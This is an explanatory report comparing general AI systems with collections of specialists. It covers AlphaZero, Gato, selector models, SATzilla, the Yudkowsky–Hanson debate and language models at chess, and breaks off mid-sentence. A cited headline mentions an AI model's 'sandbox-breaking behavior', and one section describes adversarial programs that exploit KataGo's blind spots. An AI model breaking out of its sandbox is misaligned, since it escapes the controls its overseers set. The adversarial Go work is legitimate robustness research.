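# Does general intelligence require one system that can do many tasks, or is a collection of specialised systems enough?

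## What the question asks

General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, including tasks that nobody prepared the person or machine to do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with roughly the breadth of ability that humans have. Researchers disagree about whether one system must have all of that breadth. For example, one program might play the board game Go, translate letters from Spanish and plan a week's holiday, while three specialised programs might each do one of these tasks. The three may do every task exactly as well as the single program. Some people hold that only the single program has any claim to generality. Others hold that three specialised programs are too few, but that enough of them, suitably joined, would amount to the same thing.

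AI researchers have pursued both general and specialised systems. According to Wang (2007), *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction current to February 2026, the field began with the aim of building thinking machines. In the 1970s and 1980s, mainstream researchers turned to special-purpose programs, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. In the 2000s, a smaller group adopted the name AGI to mark a return to the original aim.

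In this report, a specialist is a system built or trained for one task or one narrow family of tasks. A generalist is one trained network that does many different kinds of task. A collection is a set of specialists, whether or not anything connects them.

### Networks, training, language models and agents

Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical formula that turns one set of numbers into another, using adjustable numbers called weights. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, contains one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives the network as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the board position and θ is the weights. The network returns p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of how the game will end.

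Training sets the weights. AlphaZero's weights start out random, so its first games are random too. The program plays against itself and scores each finished game as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. It then adjusts the weights slightly to bring v closer to the real result and p closer to the moves that a look-ahead search favoured. Silver and colleagues repeated this adjustment 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions each time. The outcome is a trained network, a fixed set of weights that its owner can store, copy and run.

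A language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write an answer, it predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. People can put many tasks into words, so the same model can translate a letter, write code and draft an itinerary without a change to its weights.

An AI agent is a model that works in a loop. The model receives an observation, such as a screenshot or the contents of a file, and produces an action. Software carries out the action, and the result becomes the next observation. TechRadar's *ChatGPT got GPT-6, but you can't use it in Chat* shows how this differs from ordinary chat by comparing two modes of OpenAI's ChatGPT. In Chat the user gives direction after every reply, while in Work the user hands over a job with many steps and the software decides how to complete it.

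An agent's harness is the software around its model. It passes inputs to the model, stores its memory and runs its tools, and it can account for much of what the agent achieves. When the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that earlier Claude models had struggled with the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with a harness that supplied extra tools. Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots alone, with the network doing work that the harness used to do.

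### What "one system" can mean

Someone who calls a machine one system may have in mind one trained network, one training method or one product.

DeepMind's Gato is one system in the sense that it is one trained network. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained it on 604 tasks by converting text, images, button presses and the joint movements of a robot arm into tokens. It then played Atari games, captioned images, held conversations and stacked real blocks using a single set of weights, without switching between separate networks for games and robotics. On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, Gato scored over half of what an expert system for that task scored. Its developers usually indicate the task by showing it the start of a successful demonstration.

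AlphaZero is one system only in the sense that it is one training method. With nearly identical settings for each game, the method reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. However, Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights each time, so no single network plays all three. The general method is a considerable achievement, but it produces a collection of specialised systems.

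ChatGPT Voice is one product made of several networks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how the GPT-Live model carries on the spoken conversation. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a different model and works the result into the conversation when it arrives. In July 2026 the background model was GPT-5.5; in September OpenAI (2026) let Voice use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra instead. The user hears one voice throughout, and OpenAI can replace the background model without making Voice a different product.

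The same machine can therefore be one system or several, depending on what one counts. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations, and that both run on the same underlying model. Fable also has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If they block a request about cybersecurity, an older model called Opus 4.8 answers it; if the request concerns biology, Opus 5 does. Fable and Mythos are two products, but they are one system if one counts only their main network. Fable alone uses at least four networks: the main model, the two substitutes and one or more for the classifiers. It is still not a collection of specialists, because the main model and both substitutes are generalists.

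Even a single set of weights may have distinct parts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models with the human brain, where different regions specialise in different kinds of work. Brains may have developed this division partly to save energy. Language models face no such pressure in training, but the paper finds that they develop a modular organisation anyway. Counting networks therefore does not show how closely the abilities inside each one are connected.

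### Many tasks, or many tasks at once

"Multitasking" is ambiguous too, since it can mean being able to do many different tasks or doing several at once. A telephone exchange handles thousands of calls at once but can do nothing else. A surgeon who plays the violin and speaks Greek has three very different abilities but may never use two of them together.

Gato can do many different tasks, and GPT-Live can do two things at once, listening while it speaks, whereas OpenAI's previous voice models had to wait for the user to fall silent. On a much larger scale, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 built a prototype operating system by coordinating more than 1,000 subagents, each doing part of the job, around the clock for eight days. Doing many things at once in this way depends largely on hardware,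 because the owner of a trained network can run as many copies as the available computers allow. The debate about general intelligence concerns whether a system can do many tasks, whether or not it does them at the same time.

### The two positions

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that intelligence means solving many kinds of problem with a few compact ideas linked by analogy, and that a gifted mathematician is "clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that human expertise is itself mostly narrow and brittle, so by the same standard "an archipelago of specialized experts would constitute genuine general intelligence".

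The two sides disagree about what has to connect a system's abilities, not about the number of networks. Krakauer and colleagues direct their remark at large language models, each of which is a single network, because they suspect that such a model has accumulated separate capabilities without the ideas that would unite them. They think abilities count as intelligence only if they are connected in this way. Kilov agrees that today's language models work largely by accumulating specialised patterns, but does not think this disqualifies them. Kilov thinks that very little connection is needed, and pictures islands of skill with only "tenuous bridges" between them.

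People who try to build general systems face the same choice in practice, and Wang describes three strategies. The first is to develop separate functions and connect them later, which risks finding that the underlying techniques are incompatible. The second is to design the overall architecture and then fill in the modules, which requires deciding in advance where one mental function ends and the next begins. The third, which Wang has argued for, is to start from a single core technique and extend it, with the risk that it can't be extended far enough.

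### What a bare collection may lack

A collection of unconnected specialised systems may lack four things: a way to choose the right system for a task, a way to combine several systems on one task, competence at tasks that nobody prepared for, and learning that carries over from one task to another.

The user chooses among the three programs for Go, translation and holidays, so some of the intelligence on display is the user's. A collection that works unaided needs a selector, also called a router, to assign each task. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. By late October 2026, OpenAI had returned much of that choice to its paying customers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, they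 set the amount of thinking with a slider, and on the Plus and Pro plans the fastest setting does not automatically switch to a higher one when a request is complex.

A generalist can also be the selector that assigns tasks to other systems. Goel, in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, reports that Fable 5.2 can delegate simpler tasks to smaller models. This is awkward evidence for the view that a collection of specialised systems is enough, because if the selector has to understand every task to assign it, much of the generality may be in the selector.

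Choosing the right specialist is not enough when a task needs several of them to work together. Suppose the hotel's letter, in Spanish, warns that reception closes at eight, and the flight lands at nine. Even if the translator renders the letter perfectly and the planner produces a sensible itinerary, the traveller will be locked out unless the closing time is passed to the planner. The original ChatGPT Voice had a similar weakness. It chained three models together. The first transcribed speech, which dropped the speaker's tone of voice, the second composed a reply and the third read it aloud. OpenAI acknowledges that information could get lost between them.

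Suppose that the user invents a board game and wants an opponent the same day. None of the three programs can play it, and adding a thousand more specialised programs only makes it more likely that one of them happens to fit. Wang and Ben Goertzel defined AGI in 2007 as a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", so their definition requires an ability to learn rather than a set of finished skills.

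Recent generalist models have done well at some tasks they were not explicitly trained to do. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its Mythos-class models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, but when it tested them on this, they outperformed sophisticated models dedicated to proteins. The experimental results were unpublished, so the models could hardly have memorised the answers, but they may well have learned from closely related material. Krakauer and colleagues warn more generally that outsiders typically do not know what a language model's training data contained, so they have trouble telling a general ability from recall of similar examples.

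The specialists in a collection are most separate in how they learn. Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. AlphaZero's chess and shogi networks each started from random weights, so the shogi network could not use anything the chess network had learned about attacking a king, although the two games have much in common. Transfer can also be harmful, when training a network on a new task worsens its performance on an old one. Separate networks avoid this. How much a collection loses by keeping its specialists separate depends on whether the benefit or the harm of transfer is larger in practice.

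## What success at Go shows about general competence

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, at Go by four games to one. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. Programmers had struggled with the game for decades because they could not write down what makes a position good. Strong players judge positions by intuition and describe some as having "good shape", as Nielsen pointed out in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* (2016).

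AlphaGo's victory raised the question of whether machines were close to general intelligence. A common reply is that the victory does not show this, because AlphaGo can only play Go. This is right about AlphaGo, but it is less clear whether the objection also applies to a large collection of such programs. That depends partly on how they learn.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had first learned to imitate human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Like the later AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero has a network that outputs move probabilities and estimates the game's result.

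The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It looks ahead, using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds altogether. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play, choosing at every step the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for promising moves that the search has rarely tried:

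U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

P is the probability the network assigned to the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, "total visits" is the sum of N over all the moves in that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and total visits is 100. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average estimate of 0.50. Its bonus is 0.6 × 10 / 81, or about 0.07, so it scores 0.57. Move B has a probability of 0.1, four visits and an average estimate of 0.45. Its bonus is 0.1 × 10 / 5, or 0.20, so it scores 0.65. The next simulation tries B, because the search has hardly examined it.

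When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates that position once. The program includes the result in the average for every move that led there. After all the simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

Looking ahead greatly improves play at Go. Silver and colleagues gave the fully trained network an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

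Since the search usually finds better moves than the network alone, its results can serve as training examples. In each round, the best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. For every position, the program stores π, the share of simulations that tried each move, and z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce this quantity:

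l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's estimate of the result, v, is far from the real result. The second is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search favoured. The third keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55 per cent of them. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better examples for the next round.

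After three hours of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero was capturing stones greedily, as human beginners do. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting training.

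### What the method needs

AlphaGo Zero starts without any strategic advice, but it has important advantages. It is given the exact rules, which its search needs to work out which moves are legal, what position each move leads to and who has won. Both players can also see the whole board. Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly suited to "zero-sum games of perfect information", in which nothing is hidden and one player's gain is the other's loss.

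The method also needs a clear winner. Even in Go, the usual human ways of scoring don't give a definite result if the players stop before they have settled their borders, so the developers used a stricter scoring rule in training.

Finally, practice must be fast. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many.

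Planning a holiday meets none of these conditions. No rulebook gives the consequences of every booking, hotels have information that travellers don't, two people may disagree about whether a trip went well, and nobody can practise by taking a million trips. Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped in *AlphaGo Zero* that similar techniques would help with "other structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials. Those problems are valuable, but much of what people do in an ordinary day isn't structured in this way.

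### What carried over to other games

To turn AlphaGo Zero into AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind removed features that relied on properties specific to Go. For example, a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or mirrored, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each training position into eight. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. The researchers then changed little between chess, shogi and Go except how they represented the board and moves, and how much randomness they added to the search, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

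In the full evaluation that Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in *AlphaZero* (2018), the program outperformed its opponent in all three games. It won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a world-champion program, lost six and drew the rest. It won 91.2 per cent of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. Training took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

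Earlier chess and shogi programs each relied on large amounts of hand-coded knowledge about one game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. That description fits AlphaZero's training method, but each of the three networks it produced could play only one game.

MuZero (2019) went further by doing without a simulator of the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with three functions that the program learns:

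- h turns an observation, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and an estimate of future success, as AlphaZero's network does.

To look ahead, MuZero applies h once and then g once for each imagined action. The hidden states only have to contain what the program needs to predict rewards, good moves and results, so they don't have to resemble the board.

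MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari video games, with a median score of 2,041 per cent on a scale where a human tester scores 100. Like AlphaZero, it received the legal moves for the actual position in a board game, and it needed a numerical reward and a great deal of practice. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. They trained MuZero separately for each game, so it too is a general method that produces specialists.

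Using one network for two tasks improved play at Go. The original AlphaGo had one network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions, whereas AlphaGo Zero has a single network for both. When Silver and colleagues compared the two designs on the same training games, the single network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners, and the program that used it was about 600 Elo points stronger. They attribute this partly to faster computation, but mainly to training on both tasks, which made the network learn a common representation of the board. This is positive transfer, though only between two closely related parts of the same game.

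### Weaknesses inside Go

Even at Go, these programs have weaknesses that their results don't show. After AlphaGo lost its fourth game to Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that it was probably "superhuman with bugs". KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Experiments on it later confirmed that superhuman programs can have serious bugs.

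Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack. Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the repaired program, and this one exploited a deeper weakness. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. In a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, and often until the last move before it.

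The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play much better than any human. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

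KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary, but not adversaries that had trained further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested newer versions of KataGo and put it through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve.

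| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Best adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, practised against rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, more practice again | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
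| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings that works against the December 2023 version of KataGo. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move. Rings also defeated a different kind of network that they tried. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore positions that its own style doesn't produce.

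The new attacks mostly varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, and an amateur can learn the defence quickly. KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular rings without learning a general concept of a ring. Its skill therefore does not fully generalise even within the one game it plays.

This evidence has limits, because KataGo remains far better than humans in ordinary games and had been in wide use since 2019 before researchers deliberately searched for these weaknesses. The results also don't favour generalists over specialists, since large language models fail badly too when someone designs inputs to defeat them, as Tseng and colleagues point out.

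### The argument from Go

The argument that success at Go is no sign of general competence runs as follows:

1. Go is one narrow task.
2. The trained network that plays Go does nothing else.
3. Success at one narrow task is no evidence of general competence if the system does nothing else.
4. Therefore, the network's success at Go is no evidence that it has general competence.

AlphaGo Zero's network outputs one number for each of the 361 points on the board, one for passing and one for the likely result of the game, so it cannot produce a translation or an itinerary.

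The third premise may seem surprising, because we often treat a person's skill at a difficult game as a sign of wider ability. We know from experience with people that a human Go champion can also hold a conversation and find the way home, but this gives us no reason to expect the same of a program. The argument therefore succeeds as a claim about the network.

The claim that AlphaGo is narrow is weaker when applied to its training method. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated positions with more than 8,000 factors, many of which embodied detailed chess knowledge. Nielsen observes that its technology was useful for little besides chess. AlphaGo learned to recognise good positions from examples and practice, and similar neural networks had already learned to play 49 Atari games and to imitate the styles of painters. Nielsen concludes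 that AlphaGo was an important sign of how many problems neural networks might solve.

He also warned against concluding that, because computers could already do logic and AlphaGo had shown they could do intuition, there was nothing left for them to master. Intuition is more than one ability. Judging a Go position and judging whether a friend is upset may both feel intuitive, but a method that learns the first may be no good at the second.

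Training on a single task doesn't always produce a narrow system. Predicting the next word is one task, as playing Go is, but language models learn from text that covers almost every subject, whereas Go positions contain information only about Go.

In 2017 MIT Technology Review reported that Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist at MIT, believed no one can create general intelligence by "gluing together" existing programs that play games or categorise images. The article gave the example of a system that could both drive a car and play Go, which would be no closer to solving many kinds of new problem than a self-driving car and a Go program are separately.

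The example is convincing because joining two specialists only gives a system that does two things. But it doesn't show what would happen with thousands of specialists, or with specialists designed to work together. Poggio was speaking about the programs of 2017, and his remark is best understood as a judgement about them, since the report gives no general reason why a combination must fail.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about

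Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson drew opposite lessons from AlphaGo Zero. They had been debating for years whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Part of that debate was about where general ability would come from. Yudkowsky expected it to come from a few powerful methods, while Hanson expected it to require a great many specialised parts and a lot of accumulated knowledge, supplied by many companies.

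In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". He thought it was still evidence for his side of the debate because AlphaGo Zero was so simple. It had one network where the earlier AlphaGo had two, and no hand-made features. It used none of what people had learned about Go over many centuries, and played better as a result. Yudkowsky argued that if progress depended on accumulated knowledge and on parts from many specialised companies, one laboratory should not have been able to get so far ahead with so little of either.

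Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool of the kind computer science had produced before. Sorting algorithms and linear regression, which fits a line to data, far outperform people at their tasks in many fields. But people solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and the hard part is usually managing the combination. We can infer little from one more good tool about how many are still missing.

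Hanson also thought Go was too narrow to compare with AGI. He understood AGI as competence at almost all the mental work that matters to an economy, which is closer to what a whole nation can do than to what one company's product can do. A small team can sometimes transform a product with a single idea, but nations improve through very many small innovations, most of which they share with each other. He therefore saw a sudden leap at Go as normal for a product and as poor evidence about AGI.

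Hanson's view doesn't require a separate program for every task. A commenter on his reply compared the idea to a toolbox, which holds saws and screwdrivers that do small parts of many jobs, rather than one tool for building wardrobes and another for building chests of drawers. Such a collection could handle jobs its makers had not thought of, provided that something chose the tools and used them in the right order. This picture is more plausible than Poggio's self-driving Go player.

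Some years later, Yudkowsky judged that events had gone even further in his direction than he had expected. He was surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required to start producing generalizing systems", and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He had thought very capable AI would need tricks such as improving its own design, but it now seemed to him that AI might stay for a while at interesting levels below superintelligence.

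The success of large language models supports Yudkowsky's view of network design, since one fairly uniform design now handles a wide range of tasks. But Hanson can fairly reply that AlphaGo Zero discarded human knowledge, whereas language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, which is accumulated knowledge of just the kind he thought essential. Many current products also surround the main model with tools, memory and other models, so some of the complexity may have moved from the network into the software around it.

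Most of the evidence on this disagreement comes from systems that do many things. AlphaGo Zero showed that a simple method could replace a large body of expert knowledge in one closed game, but not how many such methods it would take to do all the tasks in an economy.

### How general-purpose models play now

Conversely, today's generalists are still much weaker at board games than the specialists. In August 2025, eight language models played a chess tournament on Google's platform Kaggle. The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* quotes grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who noted that Grok made many mistakes in the final. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* stated at the time that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every leading language model "without a doubt".

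Language models now play chess at the level of a respectable amateur. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would rate 1996 on the chess site Lichess and Claude Fable 5.2 would rate 1867. Fable's estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 11 games, compared with 61 for Astra. About one in 200 of Astra's moves and nearly one in 50 of Fable's were illegal. chessbenchllm allows a second attempt after an illegal move, but another illegal move loses the game.

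A good chess program can outperform Astra on very little hardware. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, ran a version of Stockfish on a 200 MHz computer of a type released in 1995 and estimated its rating at about 3300. This rating and Astra's are on different scales, so the gap between them is only approximate. But even with a gap of 1,000 rating points, the weaker player would score only about three points in every 1,000 games.

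However, a generalist can help build a specialist. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software*, Carlini had Claude add modern features to Crafty, a chess program from 1996. On an old computer, with ten seconds per move, Crafty's rating rose from 2,400 to 3,000. Claude also adapted Stockfish to the machine's limited memory and older processor. A model that plays chess like an amateur can therefore give its user a program that plays better than any human, as long as it has suitable software to work from.

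Language models have had less success at inventing strong players from scratch. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested game-playing algorithms that language models had discovered. The best results against Stockfish were below 7 per cent. The algorithms that combined search with learning scored at most 0.2 per cent against KataGo on a 9-by-9 Go board and 1.9 per cent on a 13-by-13 board.

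Another approach is to join a language model to a specialist. Queen, which Princeton researchers released in October 2026, combines a small language model with a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The language model takes the chess network's internal representation of the position as input, then writes a move and the reasons for it, which the chess network can't do alone. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for the combination, somewhat below the 2987 of the chess network alone, and 514 for the language model without the chess network.

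How the two parts communicate also matters. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a similar combination that predicts which moves human Go players of a given rank would choose. The language model predicted 50 per cent of strong amateurs' moves when it received the specialist's internal numbers, but 39 per cent when it received a written list of the specialist's top-ranked moves instead.

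An explanation in words is not always a reliable guide to why a Go move is good. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) examines LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and comments on them. Earlier research found that language models for Go can recommend suitable moves while explaining them wrongly and misusing terms like "atari" (a threat of immediate capture) and "sente" (having the initiative). So a single model may be able to play and explain without properly connecting the two skills.

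Generalists can attempt a wider variety of games. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes adding Werewolf, in which a team of villagers must discover through conversation which players are secretly werewolves. Language models can play because the game consists of talk, but AlphaZero's method can't handle hidden information or moves that are sentences.

### From one success to many

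Success at Go doesn't show that a system is generally competent. But we also can't conclude that a collection of such specialists, however large, would lack general competence, just as we can tell very little about what a construction company can do from the fact that one bricklayer can't build a hospital. The argument from Go depends on the system doing nothing else, which is true of each specialist in a collection but not of the collection as a whole.

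A large collection of specialised systems might still fall short of general intelligence, but the narrowness of each system is not enough to show this. An objection needs another basis, such as the difficulty of choosing among the systems, combining them or covering new tasks.

AlphaZero's training method partly solves the problem of new tasks, because it can produce new specialists. For a new board game about as complex as chess, it might train a suitable network in about nine hours. Someone would first have to write the rules as a program and provide the hardware, which for AlphaZero included 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the practice games. The method could not produce a holiday planner, because it would have no rules to simulate and no final score to learn from.

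## Choosing the right specialist for each task

The simplest way to join specialists is to put a selector in front of them. The selector examines each task and hands all of it to one specialist. A hospital receptionist does something similar when sending a patient with a swollen wrist to the fracture clinic. The receptionist doesn't need to know how to set a bone. If selectors could always be this much simpler than the specialists, a collection would need very little machinery to connect its parts.

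### The algorithm selection problem

Computer scientists have studied selectors since 1975, when Rice asked in *The Algorithm Selection Problem* how to choose among several algorithms for the same problem. In a modern version of the question, given by Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues in *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), there is a set of problems I, a set of algorithms A, and a measure m of how well each algorithm does on each problem. The aim is to build a selector S that assigns every problem i to an algorithm S(i) so that overall performance, measured by m, is as good as possible. The selector bases its choice on features of the problem that a computer can calculate quickly.

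Kerschke and colleagues judge a selector against two standards. The lower one is the single best solver, the algorithm with the best results overall. The upper one is a perfect selector, which always picks the best algorithm for each problem. The gap between them is the most that selection can gain. If one algorithm is best on every problem, there is no gap and no reason to have a selector. On problems such as scheduling, which have huge numbers of possible arrangements, the best selectors have closed between 25 and 96 per cent of the gap.

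One of these selectors is SATzilla (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011). It works on propositional satisfiability (SAT), the problem of whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For example, "A or B, and not A" is true if A is false and B is true. Engineers translate many practical problems into SAT, including planning, scheduling and checking designs for errors.

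SAT solvers have very different strengths. Some search systematically and can prove that a formula has no solution. Local search solvers start from a guess and keep changing it. They are fast on some formulas but can never prove that a formula has no solution. The local search solver Ag2wsat0 solved 62 per cent of a set of random formulas but only 23 per cent of a set from industry.

SATzilla first runs two solvers for about two seconds each in case the formula is easy. On a mixed set of formulas, the first solver alone solved a third. If both fail, SATzilla measures features of the formula, partly by running other solvers briefly. A statistical model based on the solvers' past results then predicts how well each would do. SATzilla runs the solver with the best prediction and, if that one crashes, the next best.

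Xu and colleagues allowed 1,200 seconds for each formula and counted only formulas that at least one solver could solve, so a perfect selector would score 100 per cent.

| Formulas | Best single solver | SATzilla trained on that kind | SATzilla trained on all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.4% | 97.8% | 95.8% |
| Handmade | 72.4% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| Industrial | 85.9% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| All three mixed | 62.9% | – | 92.9% |

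On the mixed set, SATzilla gained 30 of a possible 37.1 percentage points, or about 81 per cent. The general version did worst on handmade formulas. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to its selector, which often predicted incorrectly whether a handmade formula had a solution.

A specialist that is poor overall can be valuable in a collection. The solver TTS solved only 22.6 per cent of the mixed set, but the version of SATzilla for handmade formulas chose it for about one in nine of the formulas that remained after the quick first attempt, and TTS solved 92 per cent of those. But Xu and colleagues found that removing a solver can improve the whole portfolio, because the predictions used to choose between solvers are imperfect.

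SAT is also an unusually favourable case. Every solver accepts every formula, and a solver that fails runs out of time, so the user knows that it failed. A medical program that receives a legal question may give a fluent but wrong answer.

This difference also limits the usefulness of giving a task to every specialist at once instead of selecting one. Kerschke and colleagues note that a portfolio of algorithms run this way finishes almost as quickly as a perfect selector would, but needs as many processors as it has algorithms. The portfolio can stop when one algorithm solves the problem. But if twenty specialists each draft a holiday itinerary, someone still has to choose the best one after the work is done.

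### How accurate the selector must be

Suppose that each specialist scores 0.9 on its own kind of task and 0.2 on any other, and that the selector picks the right specialist with probability p. The average score of the collection is

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

If p is 0.95, the collection scores 0.865 and beats a generalist that scores 0.8 on everything. It stays ahead as long as p is above 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.857. With ten specialists and a random choice, p is 0.1 and the score is 0.27. The specialists are equally skilled in both cases, so the whole difference in score comes from the selector.

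The better the generalist, the more accurate the selector has to be. It has to be right more than 97 per cent of the time against a generalist that scores 0.88, and even a perfect selector isn't enough against one that scores above 0.9. A fairly inaccurate selector would be enough at chess and Go, where specialists are still far ahead of language models.

A collection can also include a generalist and use it when the selector's confidence is low. Suppose four-fifths of tasks are easy to identify and the selector always gets them right, while on the other fifth it is right only three-quarters of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 0.95. On the hard fifth, the specialists average 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.725, which is worse than the generalist's 0.8. Sending only those tasks to the generalist raises the overall score from 0.865 to 0.88. This requires a way to detect when the selector is likely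 to be wrong, but the selector doesn't have to become more accurate.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which is rarely true. Choosing the second-best translator for a letter does little harm, whereas choosing the Go program produces no translation. Xu and colleagues criticise the training of earlier selectors for ignoring this difference. The calculation also assumes that every task has a right specialist, which is false when no specialist covers the task.

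### Whether a collection is one agent

A well-known formal definition of intelligence treats a selector and its specialists as a single agent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They express it as

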